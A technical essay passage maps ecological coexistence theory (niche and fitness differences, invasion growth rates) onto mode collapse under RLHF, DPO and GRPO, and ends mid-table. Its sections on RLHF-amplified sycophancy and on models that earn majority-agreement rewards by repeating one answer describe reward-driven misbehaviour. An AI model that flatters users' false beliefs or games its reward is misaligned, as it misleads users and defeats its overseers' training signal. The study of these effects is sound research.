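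Either can prevent the exclusion of species 2 in the case above. The next table keeps α11 and α22 at 1 and changes the other two coefficients.

| Change | α12 | α21 | ρ | κ1/κ2 | 1/ρ | Invasion rate, species 1 | Invasion rate, species 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.81 | 1.35 | 1.23 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Equalizing | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 1.08 | 1.23 | +0.25 | +0.12 |
| Stabilizing | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 1.35 | 1.54 | +0.52 | +0.12 |

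Both changes give species 2 the same positive invasion growth rate. The equalizing change also reduces species 1's ability to recover from rarity. The stabilizing change improves recovery for both species and leaves species 1's fitness advantage unchanged.

The equalizing change allows coexistence here only because the species already differ in their niches. If ρ were 1, coexistence would require a fitness ratio strictly between 1 and 1, which is impossible. Making the species more equal would slow exclusion without preventing it, and making them exactly equal would let their relative abundances drift at random. This is why Chesson calls stabilizing mechanisms essential for stable coexistence, while equalizing mechanisms help by reducing the disadvantage that stabilization must overcome.

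Predators can have an equalizing or a stabilizing effect. If they mostly kill the dominant competitor, whatever its abundance, the effect is equalizing, because that species needs more food to replace its losses and its fitness falls closer to that of the others. If they concentrate on whichever species is common at the time, the effect is stabilizing.

### Chesson's classes of stabilizing mechanism

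Chesson's theory groups stabilizing mechanisms by whether they depend on variation in time or space. Those that don't are called fluctuation-independent, and resource partitioning is the standard example. If one bird species eats mainly large seeds and another mainly small ones, whichever species is common depletes its own food more than its competitor's. When it becomes rare, its preferred seeds become plentiful again. Specialized predators and diseases can have the same effect, since a rare species supports few of its own enemies. *Coexistence research requires more interdisciplinary communication* (Hawlena, 2022) also lists generalist predators that switch between prey, taking a disproportionate number of the common species and largely ignoring the rare one.

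The other mechanisms need variation, but variation alone is not enough. Ecologists long believed that disturbances such as storms preserve diversity by interrupting competition. Barabás and colleagues show why this reasoning fails, using the nest-site model. If one divides each species' growth rate by its birth rate and subtracts, the fraction of empty sites cancels:

r1/b1 − r2/b2 = m2/b2 − m1/b1.

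With the numbers used earlier, this difference is always 0.15, so species 1 gains on species 2 at the same pace on this scale however much the supply of sites fluctuates. Variation can preserve both species only if they respond to it differently, and in a way that benefits whichever is rare.

The storage effect can arise when species do well at different times. Suppose one desert plant germinates mainly in wet years and another mainly in dry years. When the wet-year species is common, its seedlings crowd one another in wet years. When it is rare, its seedlings face little competition in wet years because most of the other species' seeds stay dormant. Suppose a species loses 20% of its numbers in a bad year, whether it is common or rare, but in a good year grows by 25% when common and 50% when rare. Over one good and one bad year, its population stays the same size if it is common (1.25 ×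 0.8 = 1) and grows by 20% if it is rare (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2).

According to Hawlena, the storage effect has two requirements. Good conditions and competition must be related differently for rare species than for common ones, and growth in good periods must compensate for bad ones. Dormant seeds or long-lived adults can satisfy the second requirement by limiting losses, which gave the effect its name. Johnson and Hastings (2022), in *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory*, argue that the name is misleading because the effect has little to do with storage in a robust life stage. Hawlena notes that experiments rarely test both requirements. Barabás and colleagues do report estimates from two deserts, where differences in when annual plants germinate raised each species' invasion growth rate by about 0.06 per year (Chihuahuan) and 0.05 per year (Sonoran).

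Fitness-density covariance depends on whether individuals live where their species grows well. A species' overall growth rate is the average of its local growth rates, weighted by how many individuals are in each place. Suppose a species grows at +0.3 in one habitat and −0.3 in another. If its members are spread evenly, its overall rate is zero, but if 80% of them live in the better habitat, the rate is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = +0.18. The covariance promotes coexistence if species are more concentrated in favourable places when they are rare than when they are common. This can happen because a common species may crowd its best habitat, while a rare one can build up where competition is weak.

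Relative nonlinearity arises when species' growth rates follow differently shaped curves in response to the same resource. Suppose one predator's growth rises in proportion to its food supply F, while a second predator's levels off as F/(1 + F). If the supply alternates between 1 and 3 instead of staying at 2, the first predator's average growth does not change. The second predator's average growth from food falls from 0.67 to 0.63, because it gains less in good periods than it loses in bad ones. This promotes coexistence only if each species, when common, creates conditions that favour the other. The second predator, because its intake levels off, often causes its prey to rise and fall in cycles, which harm it more than the first. If the first predator becomes common and steadies the food supply, the advantage shifts back to the second.

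In effect, the variability of the resource becomes a second limiting factor. Johnson and Hastings note that the number of species relative nonlinearity can support grows, in theory, with the square of the number of resources, while the number the storage effect can support has no theoretical limit. These mechanisms can therefore resolve the paradox of the plankton in principle, but identifying which mechanism sustains the plankton in a particular lake requires further evidence.

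### An experiment with pond bacteria

To apply the theory to real organisms, ecologists have to measure how competition changes growth. Li, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Niche and fitness differences determine invasion success and impact*, did this for bacteria in test tubes. They paired each of eight native species from a pond in Atlanta with each of three other species chosen as invaders, for a total of 24 pairs.

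For each pair, they measured how fast the invader grew alone and how fast it grew when they added it to an established population of the native. They then repeated the test with the roles exchanged. The sensitivity of each species was the proportion of its growth that it lost to competition:

S = (growth alone − growth while invading) / growth alone.

With S1 for the invader and S2 for the native, the niche difference was 1 − √(S1 S2) and the fitness ratio was √(S2/S1). These formulas match the two-species model, where S1 equals α12/α22 and S2 equals α21/α11, so the niche difference is 1 − ρ and the fitness ratio is κ1/κ2. For example, if competition cut the invader's growth by 50% and the native's by 80%, the niche difference would be 0.37 and the invader would be 1.26 times as fit as the native.

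The team then introduced each invader into cultures of each native species alone and of each pair, with three replicates. *Serratia marcescens* established itself in all 108 test tubes, *Bacillus cereus* in 94 and *Staphylococcus pasteuri* in only 37. For all three invaders, the niche difference explained their success better than the fitness difference did. The fitness difference better explained how much the natives' abundances changed. Evolutionary distance, a common substitute for niche difference, did not explain either result for two of the three invaders.

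Li and colleagues' results support the idea that a distinct niche helps a rare species establish itself, while greater fitness lets it displace others. However, they measured final abundances 48 hours after the invaders arrived, so their evidence is limited to short-term invasion and does not show whether the species would coexist indefinitely. They also kept the tubes well mixed under constant conditions, which left little opportunity for mechanisms that depend on variation.

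Barabás and colleagues summarize estimates from other communities, which differ widely. Among freshwater algae in the laboratory, the fitness ratio was below 1.3 for all but one pair, but overlap was high, between 0.65 and 1.1, and only about half the species were likely to coexist. Long-lived grassland plants in western North America had an average fitness ratio of 1.5 and an average overlap of only 0.29, which would allow a pair to coexist at any fitness ratio up to 3.4. Different methods may explain part of the contrast. The grassland data covered 13 to 40 years and many plots, so they could capture the effects of variation. Studies of Californian annual plants at a single time and place suggested that most pairs could not coexist, but such studies miss any mechanism that works across years or habitats.

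### Where invasion growth rates mislead

The invasion criterion holds that species coexist if each can increase when rare while the others are established. This condition is necessary and sufficient in the two-species model, but Johnson and Hastings emphasize that in general it is neither. A successful invader can change the community in ways that later cause its own extinction. In one version of this, which ecologists call "the resident strikes back", the invader increases at first, but the established species recovers and eventually excludes it.

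Species in cyclic competition may also fail to persist together even though each can invade when rare. Suppose three species compete as in rock-paper-scissors, so that each excludes one of the others. When rock is rare, scissors excludes paper, and rock can then invade. By the same argument, so can each of the others when it is rare. Yet the three together may go through ever larger swings in abundance that bring each closer to extinction.

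Species can also coexist despite failing the invasion criterion. Some species need a minimum density to grow, for instance because individuals struggle to find mates when they are few. Two such species may coexist stably when both are common, although neither could recover after becoming rare. Barabás and colleagues also give a three-species Lotka-Volterra example without any such threshold. All three species can coexist, but species 2 and 3 cannot coexist without species 1. If species 2 excludes species 3, species 1 cannot invade, so the criterion wrongly rules out coexistence.

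A population with a positive invasion growth rate can still die out by chance once it is down to a few individuals, as Schreiber (2022) points out in *Does deterministic coexistence theory matter in a finite world*. In a standard model of random births and deaths, where individuals reproduce at rate b and die at a lower rate d, a population of n individuals eventually dies out with probability (d/b)ⁿ, as long as it remains too small to limit its own growth. If the birth rate is 10% above the death rate, a population of ten has a 39% chance of dying out, while a population of a hundred has a chance below 0.01%.

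### The dispute over niche and fitness differences

Ecologists also disagree about how far niche differences can be separated from fitness differences. Many studies plot them on perpendicular axes, as if they could vary independently, but the formulas for both contain the coefficients α12 and α21. In the exclusion case, lowering only α21 from 1.1 to 0.9 is both stabilizing and equalizing, because it reduces ρ from 0.81 to 0.73 and κ1/κ2 from 1.35 to 1.22.

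Chesson argues that the fitness ratio measures how well each species is adapted to their shared environment, while niche overlap does not depend on that adaptation. Song and colleagues object that the competition coefficients describe only the outcome of competition, which many biological processes could produce. When they modelled resource consumption explicitly, a change in one measure almost always changed the other, in a direction that depended on the details of the model. A change that seems to promote coexistence through one measure can therefore hinder it through the other.

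This weakens the common argument that very similar species need only a tiny amount of stabilization to coexist because their fitness is nearly equal. Barabás and colleagues considered two species that differ by a small amount δ in a single trait, with competition weakening as the trait difference grows. The fitness difference was proportional to δ, but the stabilization was proportional to δ², so halving the trait difference halves the fitness difference but leaves only a quarter of the stabilization. Below some trait difference, the stabilization is too weak to offset the fitness difference, and the weaker species is lost.

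The rule that species coexist when they limit themselves more than they limit each other can also fail with more than two species. In another example from Barabás and colleagues, three species are evenly spaced along a trait, each competes most strongly with itself, and none has an average advantage. Over some range of spacings, the middle species can exclude either outer species on its own, but the two outer species together can keep the middle one out. Which species persist then depends on which arrive first (a priority effect), even though comparing competition within and between species for each pair seems to favour coexistence.

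For larger communities, ecologists define stabilization as the average of the species' invasion growth rates, after adjusting for how sensitive each species is to competition. A species' fitness difference is the gap between its own adjusted rate and that average. Song and colleagues show that these quantities are not simply extensions of ρ and κ, even though they share the same names. Barabás and colleagues regard them as summary statistics that contain no information beyond the invasion growth rates. The average can also be high when one species cannot recover from rarity. For example, adjusted rates of 21 and −1 have the same average as two rates of 10. Barabás and colleagues suggest that, for conservation, the invasion growth rate of the rarest species may matter more than the community average.

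## How a small reward advantage takes most of the probability

Each training update makes some modes more probable and others less so, so a mode has a growth rate, as a species does. The table shows how the terms of the two fields correspond. This correspondence is an inference from equations of the same form, and modes do not literally reproduce or die.

| Ecology | Training | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
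| Species | Mode | i |
| Relative abundance | Share | p_i |
| Fitness | Average reward of the mode's responses | r_i |
| Per-capita growth rate | Rate of change of the logarithm of the share | d ln p_i / dt |
| Abundance at the start | Share under the reference policy | u_i |

### Exclusion without a KL penalty

Suppose that training only has to maximize the average reward, r̄ = Σ p_i r_i. Natural-gradient ascent does this in small steps, and it measures a step by how much the policy's distribution changes rather than by how much the model's parameters change. Each step chooses new shares p_i′ that maximize

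Σ p_i′ r_i − (1/η) · KL(p′ ‖ p),

where η is a small number. The divergence here compares the new shares with the current ones, not with the reference policy, so it limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can eventually go. The solution is

p_i′ = p_i exp(η r_i) / Σ_j p_j exp(η r_j).

When η is small, the logarithm of a mode's share changes by about η(r_i − r̄) per step. If one unit of time t stands for 1/η steps, this becomes

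d ln p_i / dt = r_i − r̄.

Biologists call this the replicator equation. A mode gains probability when its reward is above the policy's average and loses it when its reward is below. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of RLVR with unreliable checkers, derives the same equation as the small-step limit of this kind of update. It describes GRPO with noise-free rewards as pure selection, which moves probability from below-average to above-average types of response. Ordinary gradient ascent distorts the equation, and the distortion matters most when rewards are equal.

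For two modes, subtracting one equation from the other leaves a constant:

d ln(p_1/p_2) / dt = r_1 − r_2.

The odds of mode 1 against mode 2 therefore grow exponentially as long as training continues. A response that 51% of raters prefer has a reward lead of ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.04, over its rival. Starting from equal shares, it reaches 99% of the probability after about 115 units of time, or about 230 with half the lead. Narrowing the reward gap is thus an equalizing mechanism that delays exclusion but does not prevent it.

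Exclusion follows because a mode gains probability only if its reward exceeds the average, r̄, which is the same for every mode and rises as better modes spread. The modes affect one another only through this average, so it acts as a single limiting factor, like the empty nest sites in the ecological example. Once mode 1 has nearly all the probability, r̄ is close to r_1, and the invasion growth rate of mode 2 is r_2 − r_1, with no added advantage from being rare.

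A mode's share can grow at first and still end up small. Suppose three modes have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and start with shares of 90%, 9% and 1%. The middle mode's reward is well above the initial average, so its share grows to about 32%. As the best mode grows, the average reward rises past 0.5 and the middle mode starts to shrink. By time 10, the middle mode is down to 6% and the best one has 94%. An increase early in training is therefore poor evidence that a mode will last.

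*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) reports an experiment close to this idealized contest. The paper first trains a model to imitate a mixture of 20 behaviours, each of which answers questions under three of six labels (A to F) and refuses the rest. It then applies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to questions labelled A, D and F. One behaviour answered all three kinds, while each of the other 19 answered two at most. Its share of the mixture rose to 1, and accuracy on questions labelled B, C and E fell to zero. The result confirms exclusion under RLVR, but the reward differences were large, so it does not test how small a difference is enough to cause exclusion.

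*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward collapse to the goal of maximizing expected reward. On this account, better exploration would help a policy find good modes but would not make it keep the second-best ones.

### Traits that spread with high-reward responses

Selection can also change properties that nobody rates. Let g score some trait of a response, for example 1 if the response contains a numbered list and 0 if it does not. Weighting each response's change in probability by its trait score and adding up gives

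d E[g] / dt = Cov(g, r).

A trait spreads if it tends to occur in responses with high rewards, whether or not it causes those rewards.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved an exact version for the whole of training, from the reference policy to the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty. They use the letter β for the inverse of the penalty's strength. With β as the strength itself, their theorem is

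change in E[g] = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)],

where the covariance and the average on the right are over responses from the reference policy. When β is large, the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/β, so the trait spreads if responses that have it earn more on average than responses that lack it. When β is small, the exponential gives most of the weight to the very best responses, and the average can point the wrong way.

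An invented example shows the reversal. Half of the reference policy's responses to a prompt correct the user's false belief, and each earns a reward of 1. The other half agree with the user. Of these, 90% earn 0.6 and 10% earn 2, so agreeing responses average 0.74. With β = 2, training lowers the share of agreeing responses from 50% to 47%. With β = 0.5, it raises their share to 53%, and with β = 0.1, it raises it to over 99.9%.

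Shapira and colleagues tested how often actual reward models score agreement with a false belief, a form of sycophancy, above correction. For each prompt, they scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they drew N responses from a model and kept the one with the highest reward, increasing N made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. These rewards come from learned preferences rather than a checking program. The test selects among finished responses instead of training a model, although a model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its fine-tuned counterpart.

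The covariance theorem resembles an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes between generations. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the Price equation for language models:

change in E[g] = Cov(ω, g) + E[ω · Δg].

Here ω is a response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The first term is selection. The second, transmission, accounts for changes in a given response's trait score. Transmission is zero for traits of the output, such as whether a text contains a numbered list, because they don't depend on which version of the model wrote the text. It can be nonzero for traits of the model's internal activity, because an update may change how the model represents the same text.

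If we treat all of training as a single update, ω equals exp(r/β)/E[exp(r/β)], and the selection term of the Price equation becomes the sycophancy theorem of Shapira and colleagues. The Price equation holds for any update, whatever its cause, so *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) treats it as accounting rather than a law of evolution. The sycophancy theorem derives ω from the rewards, so it can predict a change before training, but only for a policy that reaches its optimum.

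Soubki and colleagues tested the covariance decomposition by training a small Qwen model with RLVR on multiple-choice arithmetic problems. They included a suggested answer with each problem and rewarded only correct answers. Across runs that varied the accuracy of the suggestions, the sum of the covariances closely followed the measured change in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model. Computing ω requires the updated model, so the experiment explains the change after the fact rather than predicting it.

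Because of the covariance, a style can become less common even if no rater dislikes it. This happens when the style appears more often in responses that earn lower rewards for other reasons.

### How the KL penalty helps rare modes

Adding the KL penalty to the objective changes the growth rate. The derivative of the penalized objective with respect to p_i is r_i − β ln(p_i/u_i) − β, and the final β is the same for every mode, so it cancels. What remains is

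d ln p_i / dt = f_i − f̄, with f_i = r_i − β ln(p_i/u_i),

where f̄ is the average of the f_i, weighted by the shares. A mode whose share equals its reference share gets neither a bonus nor a cost. Each halving of the share adds 0.69β to f_i, and each doubling subtracts the same amount. This is negative frequency dependence, which makes the KL penalty a stabilizing mechanism in the ecological sense.

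Under a KL penalty, a mode's bonus grows without limit as its share approaches zero. Every mode with some probability under the reference policy therefore has a positive invasion growth rate, and no finite reward gap can exclude it. In the Lotka-Volterra model, by contrast, a large enough fitness difference excludes a species.

The weakness of this protection is that the bonus grows only with the logarithm of rarity. To make up for a reward deficit of Δ, a mode's odds against its rival must fall by a factor of exp(Δ/β). The shares stop changing when all the f_i are equal, which happens at

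p_i = u_i exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j u_j exp(r_j/β).

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this known solution. It applies directly when all responses in a mode have the same reward. Otherwise, the average of exp(r/β) over the mode's reference responses replaces exp(r_i/β), so a few excellent responses can preserve a mode whose average reward is low.

The equation also shows how quickly the policy approaches this endpoint. If training starts at the reference policy,

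ln(p_1/p_2) = ln(u_1/u_2) + (Δ/β)(1 − exp(−βt)).

The penalty has little effect until t is comparable to 1/β. With Δ = 0.04 and β = 0.001, two modes that start with equal shares reach a split of 97.8% to 2.2% at t = 100, compared with 98.2% to 1.8% without the penalty. If a developer stops training there, some of the minority response remains, mainly because training was short.

### A preference of 51 to 49

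In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider two responses that split raters 51% to 49%. With no penalty (β = 0), the policy that maximizes reward always gives the majority's choice.

With the penalty and equal reference shares, the majority's choice ends with 51% of the probability at β = 1, about 60% at β = 0.1, 98% at β = 0.01 and nearly all of it at β = 0.001. The next table gives the final share of the minority's choice and adds two cases in which the reference policy favours one of the responses.

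| β | Reference share 50% | Reference share 95% | Reference share 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 95% | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 93% | 3.4% |
| 0.01 | 1.8% | 26% | 0.10% |
| 0.001 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The policy reproduces the raters' division only when β = 1 and the reference shares are equal. A large β keeps the policy near the reference shares, whatever the raters prefer. A small β gives nearly all the probability to the response the majority prefers, and in the last row even a 95% reference share for the minority's response does not prevent this.

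At β = 0.001 with equal reference shares, the minority's choice still has a positive probability and a positive invasion growth rate, so it persists in theory. But it would almost certainly be absent from any sample drawn in practice, because a system generating a billion responses to this prompt every second would take about seven and a half years, on average, to give it once.

Whether such small values of β are realistic depends on the method and the scale of the rewards, because only the ratio Δ/β matters. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used value. In the paper's example, a reward difference of 0.1 at that β makes one response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another with the same reference probability. Xiao and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 1 in their experiments, where a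 51-to-49 preference has a much smaller effect. But a 60-to-40 preference gives the majority's choice 98% of the probability even at β = 0.1.

GRPO can enlarge small reward gaps because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group of four contains two responses with a reward of 0.04 and two with a reward of 0. Their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the rewards were 4 and 0. Other variation in reward within the group weakens this effect because it raises the standard deviation.

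### What DPO shares with this account

DPO aims at the same endpoint. If 51% of a large number of labels on a pair favour response 1, the DPO loss is lowest when

σ( β [ln(p_1/u_1) − ln(p_2/u_2)] ) = 0.51.

Solving for the odds gives (u_1/u_2) · exp(0.04/β), so the table above applies to DPO as well. The outcome can be more extreme when a pair has only one label. The recorded preference is then 100 to 0, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the odds increase, for any β. The model has to generalize from other pairs to learn that opinion is divided.

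DPO training can reach the endpoint by a different path from that of the replicator equation, in which a response with an above-average reward always gains probability. The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, not on their total. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses both start at 10%, and training takes them to 5% and 0.5%. At β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58 even though the preferred response has lost half its probability. The 14.5 percentage points lost by the pair have gone to other responses.

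Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of preferred responses during such training. It cannot happen when training on a single pair if the model has a separate, freely adjustable score for every response, because each gradient step then raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's. But language models use the same parameters for all responses, so an update that makes the rejected response less likely can also make the preferred one less likely if the two share much of their wording.

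In ecological terms, two species compete and a third that was not competing takes over their space. The third response may be a harmless paraphrase or something that raters would have rejected. PPO and GRPO would sample this response once it became common, and a low reward could then make it less likely. Plain DPO trains only on its recorded pairs, so it corrects the error only if one of those pairs happens to affect the response's probability. Predictions from reward gaps alone are therefore less reliable for DPO than for methods that keep sampling from the current policy.

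### Two meanings of collapse

Some papers prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, and others argue that KL-penalized training inevitably causes it. Both use the same formula for each output's final share of the probability.

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the near-total disregard of minority preferences. In their main result, the final odds between two responses are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the odds that the rewards imply at the chosen β. If the reference policy gives one response no probability, the trained policy does the same, even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Switching to another f-divergence does not remove this dependence on the reference policy. Their proposed remedy, preference matching, changes the penalty itself.

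The team sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B to test whether reference policies are that lopsided. The models often gave one response almost all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. This is weaker evidence about modes than it may seem, because the researchers suspect that the imbalance comes from length: each additional token multiplies in another probability below one. A long response can be far less likely than a short one even if the model takes both approaches equally often, because the long approach's probability is split among many more possible wordings.

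GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) go further and argue that the objective itself specifies a collapsed policy. They show that every gradient step on the penalized objective moves the policy toward the distribution given by the formula, which they call the target. If the target is concentrated, unlimited computing power, better data and perfect optimization only bring the policy closer to it.

In their analysis, β determines whether the policy favours a response with a higher reward or one with a higher reference probability. Two responses are equally likely only when one's advantage in reward equals β times the other's advantage in log reference probability. In one simulation, the mode with the higher reference probability had a reward of 0.75 and the rarer mode had a reward of 1. By this formula, the preferred mode should switch at β = 0.132, and it did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.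 Keeping both modes common would require a β close to 0.132, and the right value differs from pair to pair. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* similarly concludes that the penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning.

A common suggestion is to reverse the penalty and average ln(π_ref/π) over the reference policy's responses, which gives the forward KL divergence. The forward version has a reputation for covering all modes, because it becomes very large if the policy neglects something that the reference policy often produces. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition does not carry over directly to reward maximization. The final shares become

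p_i = β u_i / (Λ − r_i),

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the shares sum to one. With a small β, this distribution also concentrates on the highest reward.

It concentrates much less severely, however. Applied to the 51-to-49 preference with equal reference shares, the formula leaves the minority's choice with 49%, 40%, 11% and 1.2% as β falls from 1 to 0.001. A response with a share of 1.2% appears about once in 80 samples, whereas under the usual penalty it would never appear. The same natural-gradient steps as before help to explain the difference. With the forward penalty they give

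dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄) + β (u_i − p_i).

The last term has the form ecologists use for immigration. In each unit of time, it replaces a fraction β of the policy's probability with probability distributed as in the reference policy. A mode therefore receives the same inflow however rare it becomes. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that neither direction of the penalty guarantees diversity, but the choice of direction can still determine whether users ever see a behaviour that a minority favours.

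*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), however, proves that a KL penalty avoids mode collapse. The proof derives the same exponential formula and shows that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, so does the optimal policy. This is correct, and it is the counterpart of the positive invasion growth rates above. It does not contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, who call a policy multimodal only if all high-reward responses have a high probability. A response with a share of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ has a positive probability, but not a high one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* also concludes that the policy cannot collapse to a distribution with low support. This holds if support means all responses with positive probability, but not if it means the responses that a user might encounter.

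*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that its method prevents "global mode collapse", but the term there refers to a third problem, separate from whether several good answers survive. The paper studies RLVR without known answers, in which the reward depends on agreement with the majority of the model's own responses. A model can earn that reward by learning to repeat one answer without reasoning better. The method excludes the answer's tokens from both the reward update and the KL penalty, and the proof shows that reaching agreement by degrading the reasoning would then incur a KL penalty that grows with the length of the reasoning.

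When two answers have equal rewards, as correct answers do under RLVR, the exponential terms in the formula cancel, and the odds between the answers stay at their reference values for any β. GX-Chen and colleagues also count this as collapse if the reference odds are very uneven, but that concentration predates reinforcement learning, and the objective only preserves it.

Their own experiment suggests that the target distribution is not the only cause of the collapse. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave both answers the same reward. Across a range of values of β, all but one of the runs with the standard objective ended up giving a single answer. Most, but not all, of these runs settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start. With equal rewards, the target never favours the answer that was less likely under the reference policy, so it cannot explain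 a run that settles on 2.

Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026) even use this kind of target as a remedy in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*. They worked with diffusion language models, which produce text by filling in masked words over several rounds rather than from left to right. Instead of the usual maximization of checked rewards, they trained the model to match the reference policy reweighted by an exponential of the reward. Of the training methods they evaluated directly, only theirs improved on the starting model in every combination of benchmark and response length, and its advantage persisted as they drew more samples. In a separate analysis that used a language model as judge, it also appeared to cover a wider range of correct solutions. When rewards are equal, the objective's target distribution can therefore be more diverse than the one ordinary training reaches.

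## How an early lead becomes permanent when rewards are equal

RLVR rewards all correct answers equally, so differences in reward cannot explain why some of them disappear. Instead, their shares may drift at random until one answer remains, or the more common answer may gain because it is common, which produces a priority effect. Which of these happens depends on how an update turns rewards into changes in probability. The experiments that follow use RLVR, simulations of it, or rewards for agreeing with the majority, and none uses human preferences.

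### Drift between equally good answers

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, apply the replicator equation to GRPO and conclude that training moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones without changing the ratios among the correct ones, which all earn the same reward. But sampling noise can change those ratios, and nothing restores them. They model this noise with an equation from population genetics, in which a mode's share p changes randomly with variance p(1 − p)/B per unit of time, where B is the batch size. Larger batches slow this drift but do not stop it.

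When rewards are equal, a mode's chance of eventually taking over equals its current share, as in a neutral ecological community. The noise in their model does not depend on the rewards, but GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of responses that are all correct. Drift under GRPO should therefore slow as accuracy rises.

The same analysis gives a different result for STaR, an older method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions. Under STaR, the log odds between two correct solutions change in proportion to the difference in their shares, so the more common solution becomes even more common relative to the other, even without noise.

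### Why the commoner answer gains more

The replicator equation assumes natural-gradient steps. Ordinary gradient ascent works on adjustable scores z_i, which a softmax function converts into shares: p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Let a_i = r_i − r̄ be the advantage of mode i, meaning its reward minus the policy's average. The derivative of the average reward with respect to z_i is p_i·a_i, so

d ln(p_i/p_j) / dt = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j.

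With natural-gradient steps, the right-hand side would be a_i − a_j. The additional factor of p_i comes from sampling, because a response raises its own score only when the policy produces it, and the policy produces common responses more often.

Suppose a policy assigns 30% probability to one correct answer, 20% to another and 50% to a single wrong answer. The average reward is 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong one has −0.5. The table shows one step of size 1.

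| Answer | Share before | Advantage | Change in score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer A | 30% | +0.5 | +0.15 | 36.3% |
| Correct answer B | 20% | +0.5 | +0.10 | 23.0% |
| Wrong answer | 50% | −0.5 | −0.25 | 40.6% |

Both correct answers become more likely, but the ratio of A's probability to B's rises from 1.50 to 1.58. A natural-gradient step would have raised both scores by 0.5 and left the ratio at 1.50.

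This is positive frequency dependence, and it leads to a priority effect. As long as the policy still makes some errors, a very rare correct answer loses ground to an established one. This is true whichever of the two is rare, so neither can displace the other. Wrong answers show the opposite pattern because their advantage is negative. The most common wrong answer loses ground fastest, so the wrong answers become more equal in probability.

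### From unequal samples to lost answers

In practice, each update uses K sampled responses rather than an exact average. Lochab and colleagues describe the resulting collapse as a four-step cycle that begins with unequal sampling. A mode with share p appears Kp times on average, so more common modes supply more of the sample. Even equally common modes rarely appear equally often. For example, six draws from three equally likely answers contain each answer exactly twice only 12% of the time.

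Amplification comes next. GRPO gives every correct response in a group the same advantage, A⁺, so the total push on a correct mode depends on how often it appeared, and averages A⁺Kp. As a result, the ratio between two correct modes widens. Its logarithm grows by an average of

η · A⁺ · K · (p_1 − p_2)

per update, where η is the learning rate. The larger lead makes the next sample more unequal, and the process repeats.

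The cycle ends with the loss of a mode once its share, p, is far below 1/K, where K is the group size. The mode's chance of appearing in a group, 1 − (1 − p)^K, is then only about Kp. With groups of eight, a mode with a 1% share appears in 7.7% of groups. Lochab and colleagues conclude that such a mode receives practically no learning signal and cannot recover.

That conclusion is too strong in two respects. First, the average push shrinks smoothly in proportion to the share, with no abrupt change at 1/K. Below 1/K, pushes are rare but large. Second, a mode missing from one group keeps its probability and can appear in a later one, unlike a species with no surviving members.

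Second, whether a mode loses probability when it is missing from a sample depends on what else the sample contains, although Lochab and colleagues argue that it always does. Suppose a group of four contains one correct answer with a 10% share of the probability and three copies of a wrong answer with a 60% share. The wrong answer loses more probability in the update than the correct one gains, and the rest goes to the answers missing from the sample. With small steps, missing answers lose probability only if the correct responses in the group have a higher average share than the wrong ones, as they usually do late in training.

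Rare correct modes can also miss many of the updates that do occur. *F-GRPO* (2026) studies groups that trigger an update without containing a particular rare correct answer. An update requires at least one correct and one wrong response, so if P is the total probability of correct answers and p the rare mode's share, the chance of such an update is

(1 − p)^K − (P − p)^K − (1 − P)^K.

If a policy is right half the time and a rare mode makes up 1% of its outputs, the chance that a group produces an update but misses the rare mode is 49% with groups of 2, 92% with groups of 8, 53% with groups of 64 and 0.6% with groups of 512. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare mode, so groups of moderate size carry the greatest risk. *F-GRPO* uses this reasoning to reconcile earlier findings that groups of two can match larger ones, that moderate groups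 improve accuracy but narrow the distribution, and that large groups stabilize learning.

### An experiment with three correct outputs

Lochab and colleagues tested their account in a simulation small enough to track every probability. The policy chose among 20 outputs, each with its own score, and three of them were correct. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps from three starting points, using five random seeds for each.

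| Starting ratio of the correct outputs | Winner in the five runs | Final entropy, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The commonest output every time | 16% |
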